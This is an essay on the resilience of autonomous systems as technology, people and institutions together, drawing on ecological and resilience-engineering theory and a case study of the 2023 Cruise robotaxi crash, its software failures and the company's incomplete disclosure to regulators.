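# Socio-technical resilience of autonomous systems: how technology, people and institutions fail and recover together

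## What socio-technical resilience means

Socio-technical resilience is the capacity of a technology, together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work, to withstand disruption, recover from it and change because of it. A broken lift in a block of flats shows why the definition includes people and rules. The lift stops between two floors one morning. The caretaker talks to the passengers through the door, a technician frees them and replaces a worn part, and a neighbour carries shopping upstairs for a tenant who cannot manage the steps. The motor runs again by noon, but the tenants may still be climbing the stairs that evening because the owner wants an inspector to see the lift first, and one of the passengers may avoid it for months. The technician would therefore consider the lift repaired before the tenants did.

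Autonomous systems raise the same disagreement on a larger scale. An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a period without a person directing each one. Examples are a driverless taxi, a robot that carries medicines round a hospital, and a software agent asked to repair a website. None of them works alone. The taxi needs passengers who shut the door, technicians at a depot, a permit, and a road shared with other people. A *socio-technical system* is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Vert and Sharpanskykh, 2026) lists staff, roles, software, and formal and informal rules among the elements of these systems, and places regulators, government and society in their environment. For autonomous systems it makes sense to draw the boundary wider and include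 regulators, since a regulator's decision can stop a service just as a technical failure can.

A *norm* is a social, legal, ethical or cultural requirement on behaviour, written or unwritten. A speed limit is a norm, and so is the expectation that a carer knocks before entering a bedroom. (Engineers who want a machine to check its own conduct against norms can write them as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.)

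Some of the vocabulary comes from driverless vehicles. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The law defines this in more detail, but a stable, stopped car can still cause harm if it blocks the gate of a fire station and the *first responders* (fire, ambulance and police crews) inside cannot get out. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance gives the vehicle advice or confirmation but does not steer, and the vehicle continues to drive itself.

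### From lakes to infrastructure

The current use of "resilience" for critical systems goes back to ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished constancy from persistence. Constancy matters to an engineer who builds a device for a narrow range of known conditions and corrects every small departure from the target. Holling argued that when outside changes keep disturbing a system, constancy matters less than whether the relationships that make up the system persist.

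One of his examples was a small crater lake in Italy. Its biological productivity stayed low for well over a thousand years, even as the land around it turned from steppe to grassland and then to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built a highway, the Via Cassia, which slightly changed the flow of water in the area, and this was enough to shift the lake quickly towards a different, nutrient-rich state.

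Holling described the pattern geometrically, by plotting the size of one population against the size of another, such as a predator and its prey, so that each point on the plane is a possible state of the system. If a disturbance leaves the system within a certain region, which he named the domain of attraction, its path spirals back to an equilibrium. If the disturbance pushes the system outside that region, one population or the other goes extinct. A system can be at its equilibrium and still be close to the edge of its domain, and its day-to-day behaviour may not reveal this.

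*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) defines two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before other variables and processes control its behaviour. One can increase while the other decreases. In parts of east and south Africa, wild grazers used to crop the grassland in intense bursts, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses in balance with more productive but more fragile ones. Ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses spread and the land yielded more for a time, until a drought that the grassland could once have survived turned it into scrub.

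Holling checked the idea against animal bodies. Land animals that do not regulate their temperature can survive internal temperatures across a range of about 40 degrees centigrade, and aquatic ones about 30. Birds and mammals, which hold their temperature nearly constant, can survive a range of only about 20. Tight control narrowed what the body could tolerate, but birds and mammals flourish, so it need not end in collapse. In the cases of resource management he had studied closely, Holling also saw that as agencies pursued constant yields, they grew short-sighted, industries grew dependent, and the public lost trust. The idea later spread to technology. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, points to *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a design science of resilience and acknowledged their debt to Holling.

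### Woods's four senses

By the time engineers adopted the word "resilience", it had several meanings. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprise. His paper *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (2015) sorts the technical uses of the word into four groups. An invented hospital can illustrate all four. Its robots carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, normally making 40 deliveries an hour.

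- **Rebound** is the return to equilibrium after a shock. The wireless network fails, the robots stop, and by the afternoon they are back at 40 an hour.
- **Robustness** is the capacity to absorb a disturbance without losing function. The hospital has a second network, and the failure of the main one delays nothing.
- **Graceful extensibility** is the capacity to stretch when a surprise goes beyond what anyone designed for. The pharmacy floods, and within an hour the staff have set up a temporary one in a lecture room and redrawn the robots' routes.
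- **Sustained adaptability** is a property of the whole network of people and machines: it keeps its ability to adapt as conditions change over the years. The hospital can still run its deliveries after the robots' maker has gone bankrupt and two wards have moved.

Rebound and robustness together come close to what Holling called engineering resilience. Graceful extensibility, the sense Woods developed furthest, concerns what happens when a system reaches its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance once events push the system past those limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) proposed watching for saturation, the point at which current demands leave a system no room to respond to the next event. In the hospital, saturation might occur when every porter is already carrying medicines by hand and another robot stops.

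Woods described three ways in which such stretching fails. Responses may be too slow to keep up with cascading problems. Groups pursuing their own goals may get in each other's way, as when the pharmacy sends out more robots to clear its backlog and jams the corridor that the emergency department needs. Or an organisation may keep using a method despite new evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Before the accident, managers under production pressure had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

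People do most of the adapting, and Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, explains why organisations often overlook them. He uses the American soldiers' acronym SNAFU ("situation normal, all fouled up") for the everyday state of complex systems, and "SNAFU catching" for the work of coping when plans break down. People who do this work well make it look easy, so a distant manager sees a smooth record, concludes that the design is sound, and may cut the staff who kept it smooth. When something does go wrong, organisations usually insist that everyone stick to the rules, which Woods argues discourages the initiative needed to handle the next surprise.

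That last argument is hard to reconcile with norms such as traffic rules. An autonomous system that improvises its way past a traffic rule has adapted, but hardly in a way that anyone wants. Woods criticises rigid adherence to an organisation's own plans and procedures, and it would be a mistake to extend his point to public law. His evidence is mainly case studies from emergency rooms, space mission control and the teams that keep large websites running. In these cases people repeatedly catch failures, but the studies do not measure how often people fail to catch them or show that only people could do it, though Woods calls it a fundamentally human capability.

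### Robustness against adaptivity

A system can have too much of the qualities that the four senses describe, as Schweitzer (2026), a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in the keynote lecture *Resilience*. He builds resilience from two components: robustness, the structural ability to withstand shocks, and adaptivity, the ability to respond to change. A system with little of either is in trouble, but so is one with a great deal of both, because managers who can easily change everything tend to do so, and constant reorganisation weakens the structure that made the system robust. The more closely a system fits one situation, the less ready it is for a different kind of shock. Resilience is then a compromise between robustness and adaptivity, and pursuing peak performance often reduces it.

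Schweitzer distinguishes first-order solutions, which do more of the same, such as giving a larger subsidy to a declining industry, from second-order solutions, which change the system itself. He acknowledges that second-order solutions are much riskier and that nobody can tell beforehand which kind will work better.

He also reports a model of how failures cascade through a network. When the members are nearly identical, a tiny change in conditions can take the network from no failures to total failure, because they all give way at once. In a more varied network, the sturdier members stop the spread. A fleet of robots with the same software and the same map is about as uniform as a network can get. On this reasoning, the hospital's porters protect its deliveries partly because they do not fail for the same reasons as the robots. The lecture is mainly about human organisations, and much of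 it rests on models and schematic drawings, so applying it to robots is an inference.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) ask whether adaptivity in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supply and transport, should come from the machines or from the people around them. Designers build AI systems to handle uncertainty that past data can represent. Crises produce cascading failures and surprises that past data do not contain, and a system may respond by freezing, repeating an earlier response or behaving erratically. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore argue for *bounded autonomy*, in which people set the limits within which a machine acts and decide how much human judgement each task needs.

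Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. A machine may act alone, within preset safety limits, where people are too slow, as when balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds. During steady operation and routine maintenance, a person supervises the machine and can override it. For decisions with serious consequences, which they say include restoring a service after a failure, the machine must wait for a person's approval. In a crisis, people take strategic command and set the goals and limits. One infrastructure may need several of these modes at once or have to switch between them.

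Their argument is conceptual, and no trial of the modes supports it. They also give the main reason for caution, which is that stress and information overload degrade human judgement too, and a stream of alerts can overwhelm an operator. For example, requiring a person to approve each restart protects nobody if that person has forty requests on the screen and ten seconds for each.

### Relations, structures and practices

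Bounded autonomy divides the work between machine and operator, but it leaves open how the wider system keeps working under strain. *Sociotechnical Resilience* (Amir and Kant, 2018) addresses that question. It identifies three constituents of resilience in systems that are part social and part technical, and grounds them in the broader idea of *transformability*, the ability of such a system to shift from one form to another after a shock, with the emphasis on what people do intentionally. Amir, Tantri and Tasic (2018) applied this account to public transport in Singapore and give short definitions of the three constituents. The examples here again come from the hospital.

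*Informational relations* are the ways people, groups and institutions produce, pass on and use information. The same fault can have different effects depending on these relations. Suppose a hospital robot carrying medicine gets stuck in a doorway. If a nurse finds it and knows whom to call, and the person who answers can see which medicine it is carrying, the pharmacy can send a second dose within minutes. If the alarm goes only to the manufacturer, the ward does not know that the medicine is delayed.

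*Sociomaterial structures* are the social and physical things that shape one another in everyday activity. The robots' route, the width of the corridor and the staff's habit of parking trolleys along one wall form one such structure. A cleaner who moves the trolleys changes the conditions the robots work in.

*Anticipatory practices* are routines that prepare people for uncertain situations. For example, the hospital might switch off the robots for an hour each month and have the porters deliver by hand, so that they remember the routes and find out which doors no longer open without a robot's signal.

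To illustrate transformability, suppose the flooded pharmacy stays shut for a week. The hospital places small stocks of medicine on each ward, gives the porters fixed rounds and has the robots carry linen. It deliberately runs a different delivery system for that week, and may decide to keep the ward stocks afterwards. If resilience were defined as a return to the former state, keeping them would count as a failure to recover.

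Tantri and Amir (2019) later tried to put the account into a computer model in *Modeling a Simulation for Sociotechnical Resilience*. They compared random recovery, which stood in for an unprepared response, with informed recovery, in which reports from the field help a command centre decide what to do. Their results suggested that being able to rearrange the organisation itself is important. A simulation can only work out the consequences of its makers' assumptions, so this one illustrates the theory more than it confirms it. The 2018 account also offers no scale for comparing hospitals, but it is useful as a guide to where to look.

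British research on autonomous systems uses a broader definition. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, funded a resilience programme led by Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at York. The University of York's *Resilient autonomous systems* defines the resilience of these systems as their ability to avoid, withstand, recover from, adapt to and evolve with uncertainty, change and disruption. A hospital robot avoids trouble when it declines to enter a lift on a low battery, withstands it when it keeps working safely after losing a sensor, and recovers when it restarts after a crash. On a natural reading of the last two verbs, the robot adapts when it takes another corridor because its usual one is closed, and it evolves when its makers and the hospital change the software, training and rules so that the next closure causes no difficulty.

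York's definition describes the machine as evolving, although in this sense people largely make the changes. The programme's mix of disciplines reflects their role. According to the University of York's *UKRI trustworthy autonomous systems node in resilience*, the programme combines computer science, engineering and mathematics with law, philosophy and psychology, across five universities, to produce a toolbox of principles and methods for engineers.

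### Measuring lost performance

Engineers who want a number usually take the performance that a system loses between the start of a disruption and the return to normal. With N(t) for normal performance at time t and A(t) for actual performance, the loss is

L = ∫ [N(t) − A(t)] dt, from t = t₀ to t = t₁,

where t₀ is the moment at which performance begins to fall and t₁ the moment at which it is back to normal. On a graph, L is the area between the line of normal performance and the curve of actual performance. A smaller area means a shallower fall, a quicker return, or both.

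Suppose the hospital's network fails at 08:00. The robots stop for an hour, run at half their normal rate for two hours, and then return steadily to the full rate over the next two hours.

| Period | Normal rate (deliveries per hour) | Actual rate | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:00 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 09:00–11:00 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 11:00–13:00 | 40 | rises steadily from 20 to 40 | 20 |
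| Total | | | 100 |

Over the last two hours the gap shrinks evenly from 20 deliveries an hour to zero, so the area is a triangle, and the loss is half of 2 × 20, or 20 deliveries. The total loss over the five hours is half of the 200 deliveries the hospital would normally have made.

The measure is useful for comparing designs. If a second network costs less than the trouble caused by 100 late deliveries, the hospital should probably buy one. The measure also fits Schweitzer's point that breakdown tends to be fast and recovery slow. Slowing the decline can therefore help a lot, because the system doesn't fall as far and recovery starts from a higher level.

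But a single total does not show how the loss was spread over time. A complete stop of two and a half hours, followed by an instant return to full service, also means 100 missed deliveries. For a patient who needs a drug every two hours, that could be far worse than five hours of partial service.

The total also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose porters carry ten deliveries an hour by hand from 08:00 until 11:00. The robots have still lost 100 deliveries, but the delivery service has lost only 70. Neither curve shows the work the porters would otherwise have done, which might have included moving patients to surgery. The porters' deliveries are an example of the nearly invisible work that Woods describes, and they make the disruption look smaller than it was.

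Some systems have no steady N(t) to measure against. Schweitzer notes that many organisations face a new shock before they have recovered from the last one, so their performance never settles. An analyst then has to choose what counts as normal.

### Two kinds of recovery

A more basic problem with the curve is that it measures only output. The engineers could restore the full 40 deliveries an hour at 13:00 by loading an old map on which the shortest way to two wards runs through a corridor that the hospital has since reserved as a fire escape. The curve would show a full recovery, and the loss would stop growing at 100, even though the robots would be blocking an escape route several times an hour.

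Or suppose the engineers repair the fleet properly by 13:00, but during the failure a robot left a strong painkiller unattended in a public corridor. The hospital's safety committee bars the robots for three weeks while it investigates. Output is zero for those three weeks, so the curve looks the same as if the fleet were still broken. To return the robots to service, the hospital must convince the committee that they are safe, which takes evidence and perhaps a new lock on the drawer rather than more repairs.

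Two working labels, neither standard in the literature, distinguish these situations. *Technical recovery* means that the system performs its function again. *Institutional recovery* means that those entitled to permit, refuse or use the system accept its return. In the hospital, these people include the safety committee, the nurses who may decline to hand over medicines, and in some matters the patients. They may disagree or decide at different times, and they may accept the robots with conditions, such as use only in the daytime or only on some wards.

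Institutional recovery usually follows technical recovery, but it can come first. A manager who is short of porters may put the robots back to work before anyone has found the fault. People may also accept robots that still break a norm. In the case of the old map, the committee might well accept the fleet back at 13:00 because nobody has yet noticed the fire escape. Working, being accepted and complying with the applicable norms are separate conditions, and a system can meet any one of them while failing another.

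*The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, a chapter that offers a working definition for the field, counts a system as resilient if it can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so continue to perform "as required". That phrase leaves room for different readings, so an engineer may take it to mean 40 deliveries an hour, while a fire officer will have a different requirement in mind.

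### Objections to the concept

Many scholars doubt that a term with so many meanings is useful. Healy (2018) observes that the fundamental character of resilience remains unclear even as the concept becomes more prominent, and that socio-technical resilience is more ambiguous still because it cuts across traditional disciplines. Vert and Sharpanskykh found 484 different conceptualisations of the resilience of socio-technical systems in 88 review papers.

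Vert and Sharpanskykh also offer the most systematic reply. When the 484 versions are sorted by meaning, four elements recur: something positive, a negative event, particular actions, and constraints on those actions. Vert and Sharpanskykh conclude that most of the rival views complement one another and converge on a broad consensus. *The Evolution of Resilience* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the search for a unified theory misapplies a concept whose many meanings make it both attractive and dangerous, and that people who use the concept should be careful about which kind of resilience they put into effect.

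The shared ingredients do not settle practical choices. "Keep the deliveries going despite a flood" and "turn the delivery service into something else after a flood" both contain a good thing, a bad event and an action, but they call for different budgets. *On the Resilience of Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper on design, lists questions that a designer has to answer in each case: whether the system should change or stay the same, where any change should take place, and which system or part of a system to make resilient. The designer has to discuss these questions with the people concerned. The term can therefore be made precise in each case, provided somebody specifies which system, disturbance and function they mean.

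A different complaint is that harmful systems can be resilient too. Holling's scrubland persists, and so does a lake full of algae. Schweitzer argues that well-performing social arrangements are often unstable, while a failed state or a corrupt administration can be very hard to dislodge. Healy studied the Australian electricity industry, where household solar panels threatened the established business. He finds that the defenders of the status quo undermined the resilience of the wider system.

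It seems better to treat resilience as a description, like strength, and to judge separately what a resilient system does. Reserving the word for good systems would hide the fact that a resilient system can do harm. For an autonomous system, that judgement rests largely on norms. A hospital delivery robot that always finds a way through a crowd is resilient in Woods's sense, but if it does so by pushing people aside, the hospital ought to want it less resilient.

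Writers on politics press hardest on the question "Resilient for whom?", which engineering definitions often leave unanswered. Healy, drawing on earlier critics, notes that governments can present resilience as an individual duty, giving people the responsibility without the resources. He also cites a concern that as customers who can afford solar panels leave the grid and prices rise, those least able to pay remain on it. The political theorist Mark Neocleous went further and claimed that resilience serves state control and capitalism. *Resilience as the policing of critique* calls this claim politically powerful but somewhat preformulated, since resilience thinking rose to power without any particular set of actors promoting it.

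The reply addresses where the idea came from, but not who is burdened once an organisation adopts it. In the invented hospital, the loss fell from 100 to 70 when the porters picked up ten deliveries an hour, so the service looked more resilient. But that improvement may have relied on unpaid work by the porters, and on longer waits for surgery patients if nobody covered the tasks the porters had left.

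## The Cruise robotaxi that moved again after a collision

In the hypothetical hospital, the robots could be ready for work weeks before the safety committee would allow them back. Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco, also found that a technical fix was not enough to return its cars to service. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet further with her trapped underneath. Within about a month, Cruise had software that would have kept the car still, but its driverless service in California never resumed.

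General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. The company began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It answered to three regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless cars on the state's roads, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to charge passengers for rides, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety for the federal government. Relations with the city were already strained. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) recounts that Cruise's cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and that after one of them collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to scale back.

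The fullest account of the crash is a filing that Cruise (2024) made to the CPUC that January. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM had hired, and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview the regulators. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise.

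### The collision

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police later judged that driver most at fault.

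Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's own recordings. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
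| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It sets off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Fire crews had to lift the car with heavy rescue tools to free her.

### Why pulling over made things worse

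After a collision, Cruise's software selected one of several responses based on its estimate of the collision's severity, which depended partly on which side of the car was hit. In the most cautious response, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. In a milder one, it pulled over to the outermost lane to reach its minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

The software misidentified which side of the car had hit the woman. It located impacts by using the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) to track nearby objects up to the instant before contact. By then most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view. Only one raised leg was visible, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, which triggered the pull-over.

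Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car paused for about a twentieth of a second and moved off.

Exponent found that continuing to identify the object as a person would not, by itself, have kept the car still. When responding to a collision, the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Better recognition would have helped only if it also gave the object's correct position.

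The software also did not detect the woman under the car before the car stopped for the second time. The car stopped because her body resisted its motion and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, which the software classified as a loss of driving ability. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop, so a check meant for mechanical trouble probably kept her from being dragged farther.

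Pulling over after a crash reduces risk if the space around and beneath the car is clear. The software would have needed to combine several pieces of information the car was already collecting to establish that. It had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The wheels were also behaving oddly. A human driver would have needed much less information. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have felt an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

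Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The parts worked as designed, but the design did not cover the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which ordinary repairs to the car could not have fixed.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Evidence of the dragging existed that night but was scattered. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving. In notes Cruise took the following week, one of them described seeing and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to check these accounts. At the scene, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled after the impact. His pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. The full 45-second video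 was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28 a.m., when it finished processing the rest of the car's data. In Amir and Kant's terms, the informational relations failed even though the cameras worked.

Meanwhile, Cruise first graded the crash as minor and did not raise it to the most serious level until two hours after it happened. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room", where they focused almost entirely on the press. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise was right that these stories were misleading, and it had a short video that proved it.

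At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, wrote in the war room that the car had driven on after its first stop. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and Wood said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a meeting at 6:00 where the dragging came up, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to correct the press statement. One employee summed up their position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and showed them a video that ended at that point.

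### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise planned to play the full video for the officials and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that the video would "speak for itself". Wood, an engineer, was to play it from his computer at home.

| Audience on 3 October | The video | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Played twice, with connection problems | No |
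| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Froze or went blank several times | No |
| DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, by telephone, about 12:30 p.m. | Not shown; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Played up to six times without trouble | Yes, because the officials asked |

Cruise's silence about the car's second movement at the NHTSA meeting is hard to explain by ignorance. Notes from the preparatory session show that a senior Cruise lawyer regarded that movement as the biggest issue and expected to have to explain it. At the meeting itself the connection kept failing, and at least two participants said Wood paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise described what the rest of the video showed. NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About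 an hour later Cruise filed the written report that federal rules require within a day of such a crash. It left out the dragging, although the form asks for details of what happened after the crash. The ten-day report omitted it too. A paralegal prepared both reports. He said he had not known of the dragging when he wrote the first, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second.

What the DMV saw is still unclear. The department maintained that the footage ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing the full video, but one of them agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer did not settle the matter. Some participants thought the officials had looked away in shock. Cruise's chief legal officer said he left the meeting unaware of the dragging. The department did not have its own copy of the full video until 13 October.

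The afternoon meeting with the city comes closest to a controlled comparison. Wood again played the full video, this time without interruption, and the officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. This suggests the connection problems mattered. But Cruise's staff could see the video failing in the earlier meetings, and saying in one sentence that the car had moved again would have made up for it.

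### Intent, leadership and what the report leaves out

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence reviewed to that date did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials the same day, which would make little sense if Cruise were trying to hide it from the DMV. However, some employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed. Quinn Emanuel reasoned that this relief does not prove there was a plan to mislead the DMV. That is fair, but it does not explain why nobody corrected the omission after recognising it.

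The law firm Quinn Emanuel severely criticized Cruise's leadership. It found that nobody was in charge of what Cruise told the authorities, that different people attended different meetings, and that some briefed officials without having seen the full video. Senior executives disbanded the war room within a day. The firm also described an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise accepted these conclusions in a public statement and reported that nine people had left in December over the response, in addition to the chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications.

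In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith identified gaps in Quinn Emanuel's report. It quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client. The omission matters because Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third written report to NHTSA, filed on 3 November, only after GM had urged it to. Some witnesses were unavailable, partly because Cruise had by then dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. Exponent's annex is so heavily redacted that even the number of cameras on the car is missing.

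Smith's main charge is that Cruise misled reporters, and through them the public, whatever happened in the briefings. He argues that at some point this became intentional. The record supports him, since the leaders who chose not to change the press statement knew by then that it was incomplete. He also objects to talk of "restoring" trust, because this assumes that Cruise had it to begin with, and asks instead what the company must do to earn it. He is almost as critical of the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because it leaves out the human driver who struck her first and fled.

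### Suspension, recall and penalties

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into four incidents involving pedestrians, including this one. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The DMV said the car's behaviour raised concerns that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over had made it harder for the department to judge the vehicles' safety.

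Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets a few days later. On 2 November it filed a recall covering the driving systems of 950 vehicles. Cruise said the remedy, a software update, would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. If so, the company had recovered technically, at least from this fault. Institutional recovery required much more. Before it would consider lifting the suspension, the DMV required eight items, including an analysis of the cause, proof that the changes worked, and an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete data at the start.

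The penalties followed over the next year. In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case over incomplete information and misleading public comments, and in June the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. On 30 September NHTSA announced a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. On 14 November the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission concerned a written report, not the briefings, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent hard to treat as clearing the company.

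All three penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million, were for Cruise's reporting rather than its car's driving. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and resources needed to expand the business.

### Koopman's lessons against the record

Koopman used the same two reports to draw lessons for engineers, a subject Quinn Emanuel had excluded from its review. The evidence supports some of his lessons better than others.

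Koopman argues that the car had enough time to avoid hitting the woman at all. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact if the command had come at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in the lane. To avoid her by reacting to her arrival, the software would therefore have had to detect her and decide to brake instantly, which is a limiting case more than a realistic standard. Exponent's wording, that the collision "may not have been avoidable", seems about right, and Cruise went further than its consultants when it said publicly that the car "unavoidably struck her". A weaker version of Koopman's point does hold, because the car sent no braking command for about half a second after she landed, and Exponent accepts that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe.

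Koopman makes a stronger argument about the robotaxi's earlier behavior. Nearly five seconds before it hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between the two. The software did not consider that possibility when planning the robotaxi's route because it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi itself. A cautious driver who sees someone stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane might well slow down, although Exponent doubts that a reasonable driver would have avoided the crash.

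Koopman also notes that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. He considers this inconsistent with California's traffic code. The code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crossing to take due care and to reduce speed or take "any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety, so the violation is arguable. The prediction was correct, but acting on it meant that the car was moving faster when something unexpected happened.

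Koopman's most useful lesson is that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance if necessary. The recall is good evidence for this, since Cruise's remedy was to make the car stay put in such a case. However, a stationary car can hold up an ambulance or cause a second crash, and Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much criticism. A general rule would also need to account for how often moving away prevents harm, which nobody can tell from this one collision. But here a pause of a few seconds would have been enough for a remote operator to look and listen, and it is difficult to see what harm that would have done.

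Koopman also believes that Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early. A driver on board would very probably have prevented the dragging, as Exponent's remark about an alert driver implies, but it is much less certain that one would have prevented the first impact. Koopman also finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors alerted the city's emergency services. A bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's report does not rule out a call from Cruise or its contractors, but a company that runs cars without drivers ought to have a routine for making one.

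### The crash or the disclosure

Koopman's last lesson is that Cruise's failure to disclose, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason the company had to shut down. The sequence of events gives this some support. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, and the DMV had the full video a week later. On 16 October, DMV officials told Cruise that they felt misled, but according to a Cruise employee, a DMV official still spoke that day of closing the matter and moving on to the company's expansion plans. The DMV let the cars keep running until 24 October. If it had considered the car's behaviour alone intolerable, it would presumably have acted sooner.

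But agencies also need time to investigate, and the DMV's first ground for suspension concerned the car. Only two of the eight items it required for reinstatement were directly about the missing information. NHTSA had the full video within hours and still opened an investigation, and the recall addressed a defect unrelated to Cruise's candor. The crash alone would probably have led to some restriction on the fleet. The incomplete disclosure probably made the restriction harsher and much harder to lift, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of one crash has reason to doubt its evidence that it can prevent another.

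Full disclosure on 3 October might even have brought an earlier suspension. Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. If they had grounded the fleet and told the DMV why, the stoppage might have been shorter, but no other company had the same crash and behaved differently, so there is no case to compare. Cruise's history of blocking emergency crews and the city's anger at the company may also have influenced the suspension, and none of the officials who ordered it gave Quinn Emanuel their account. GM's withdrawal is even harder to attribute to one cause, because the crash, the lost permission and the cost of the business were all reasons to withdraw.

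## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

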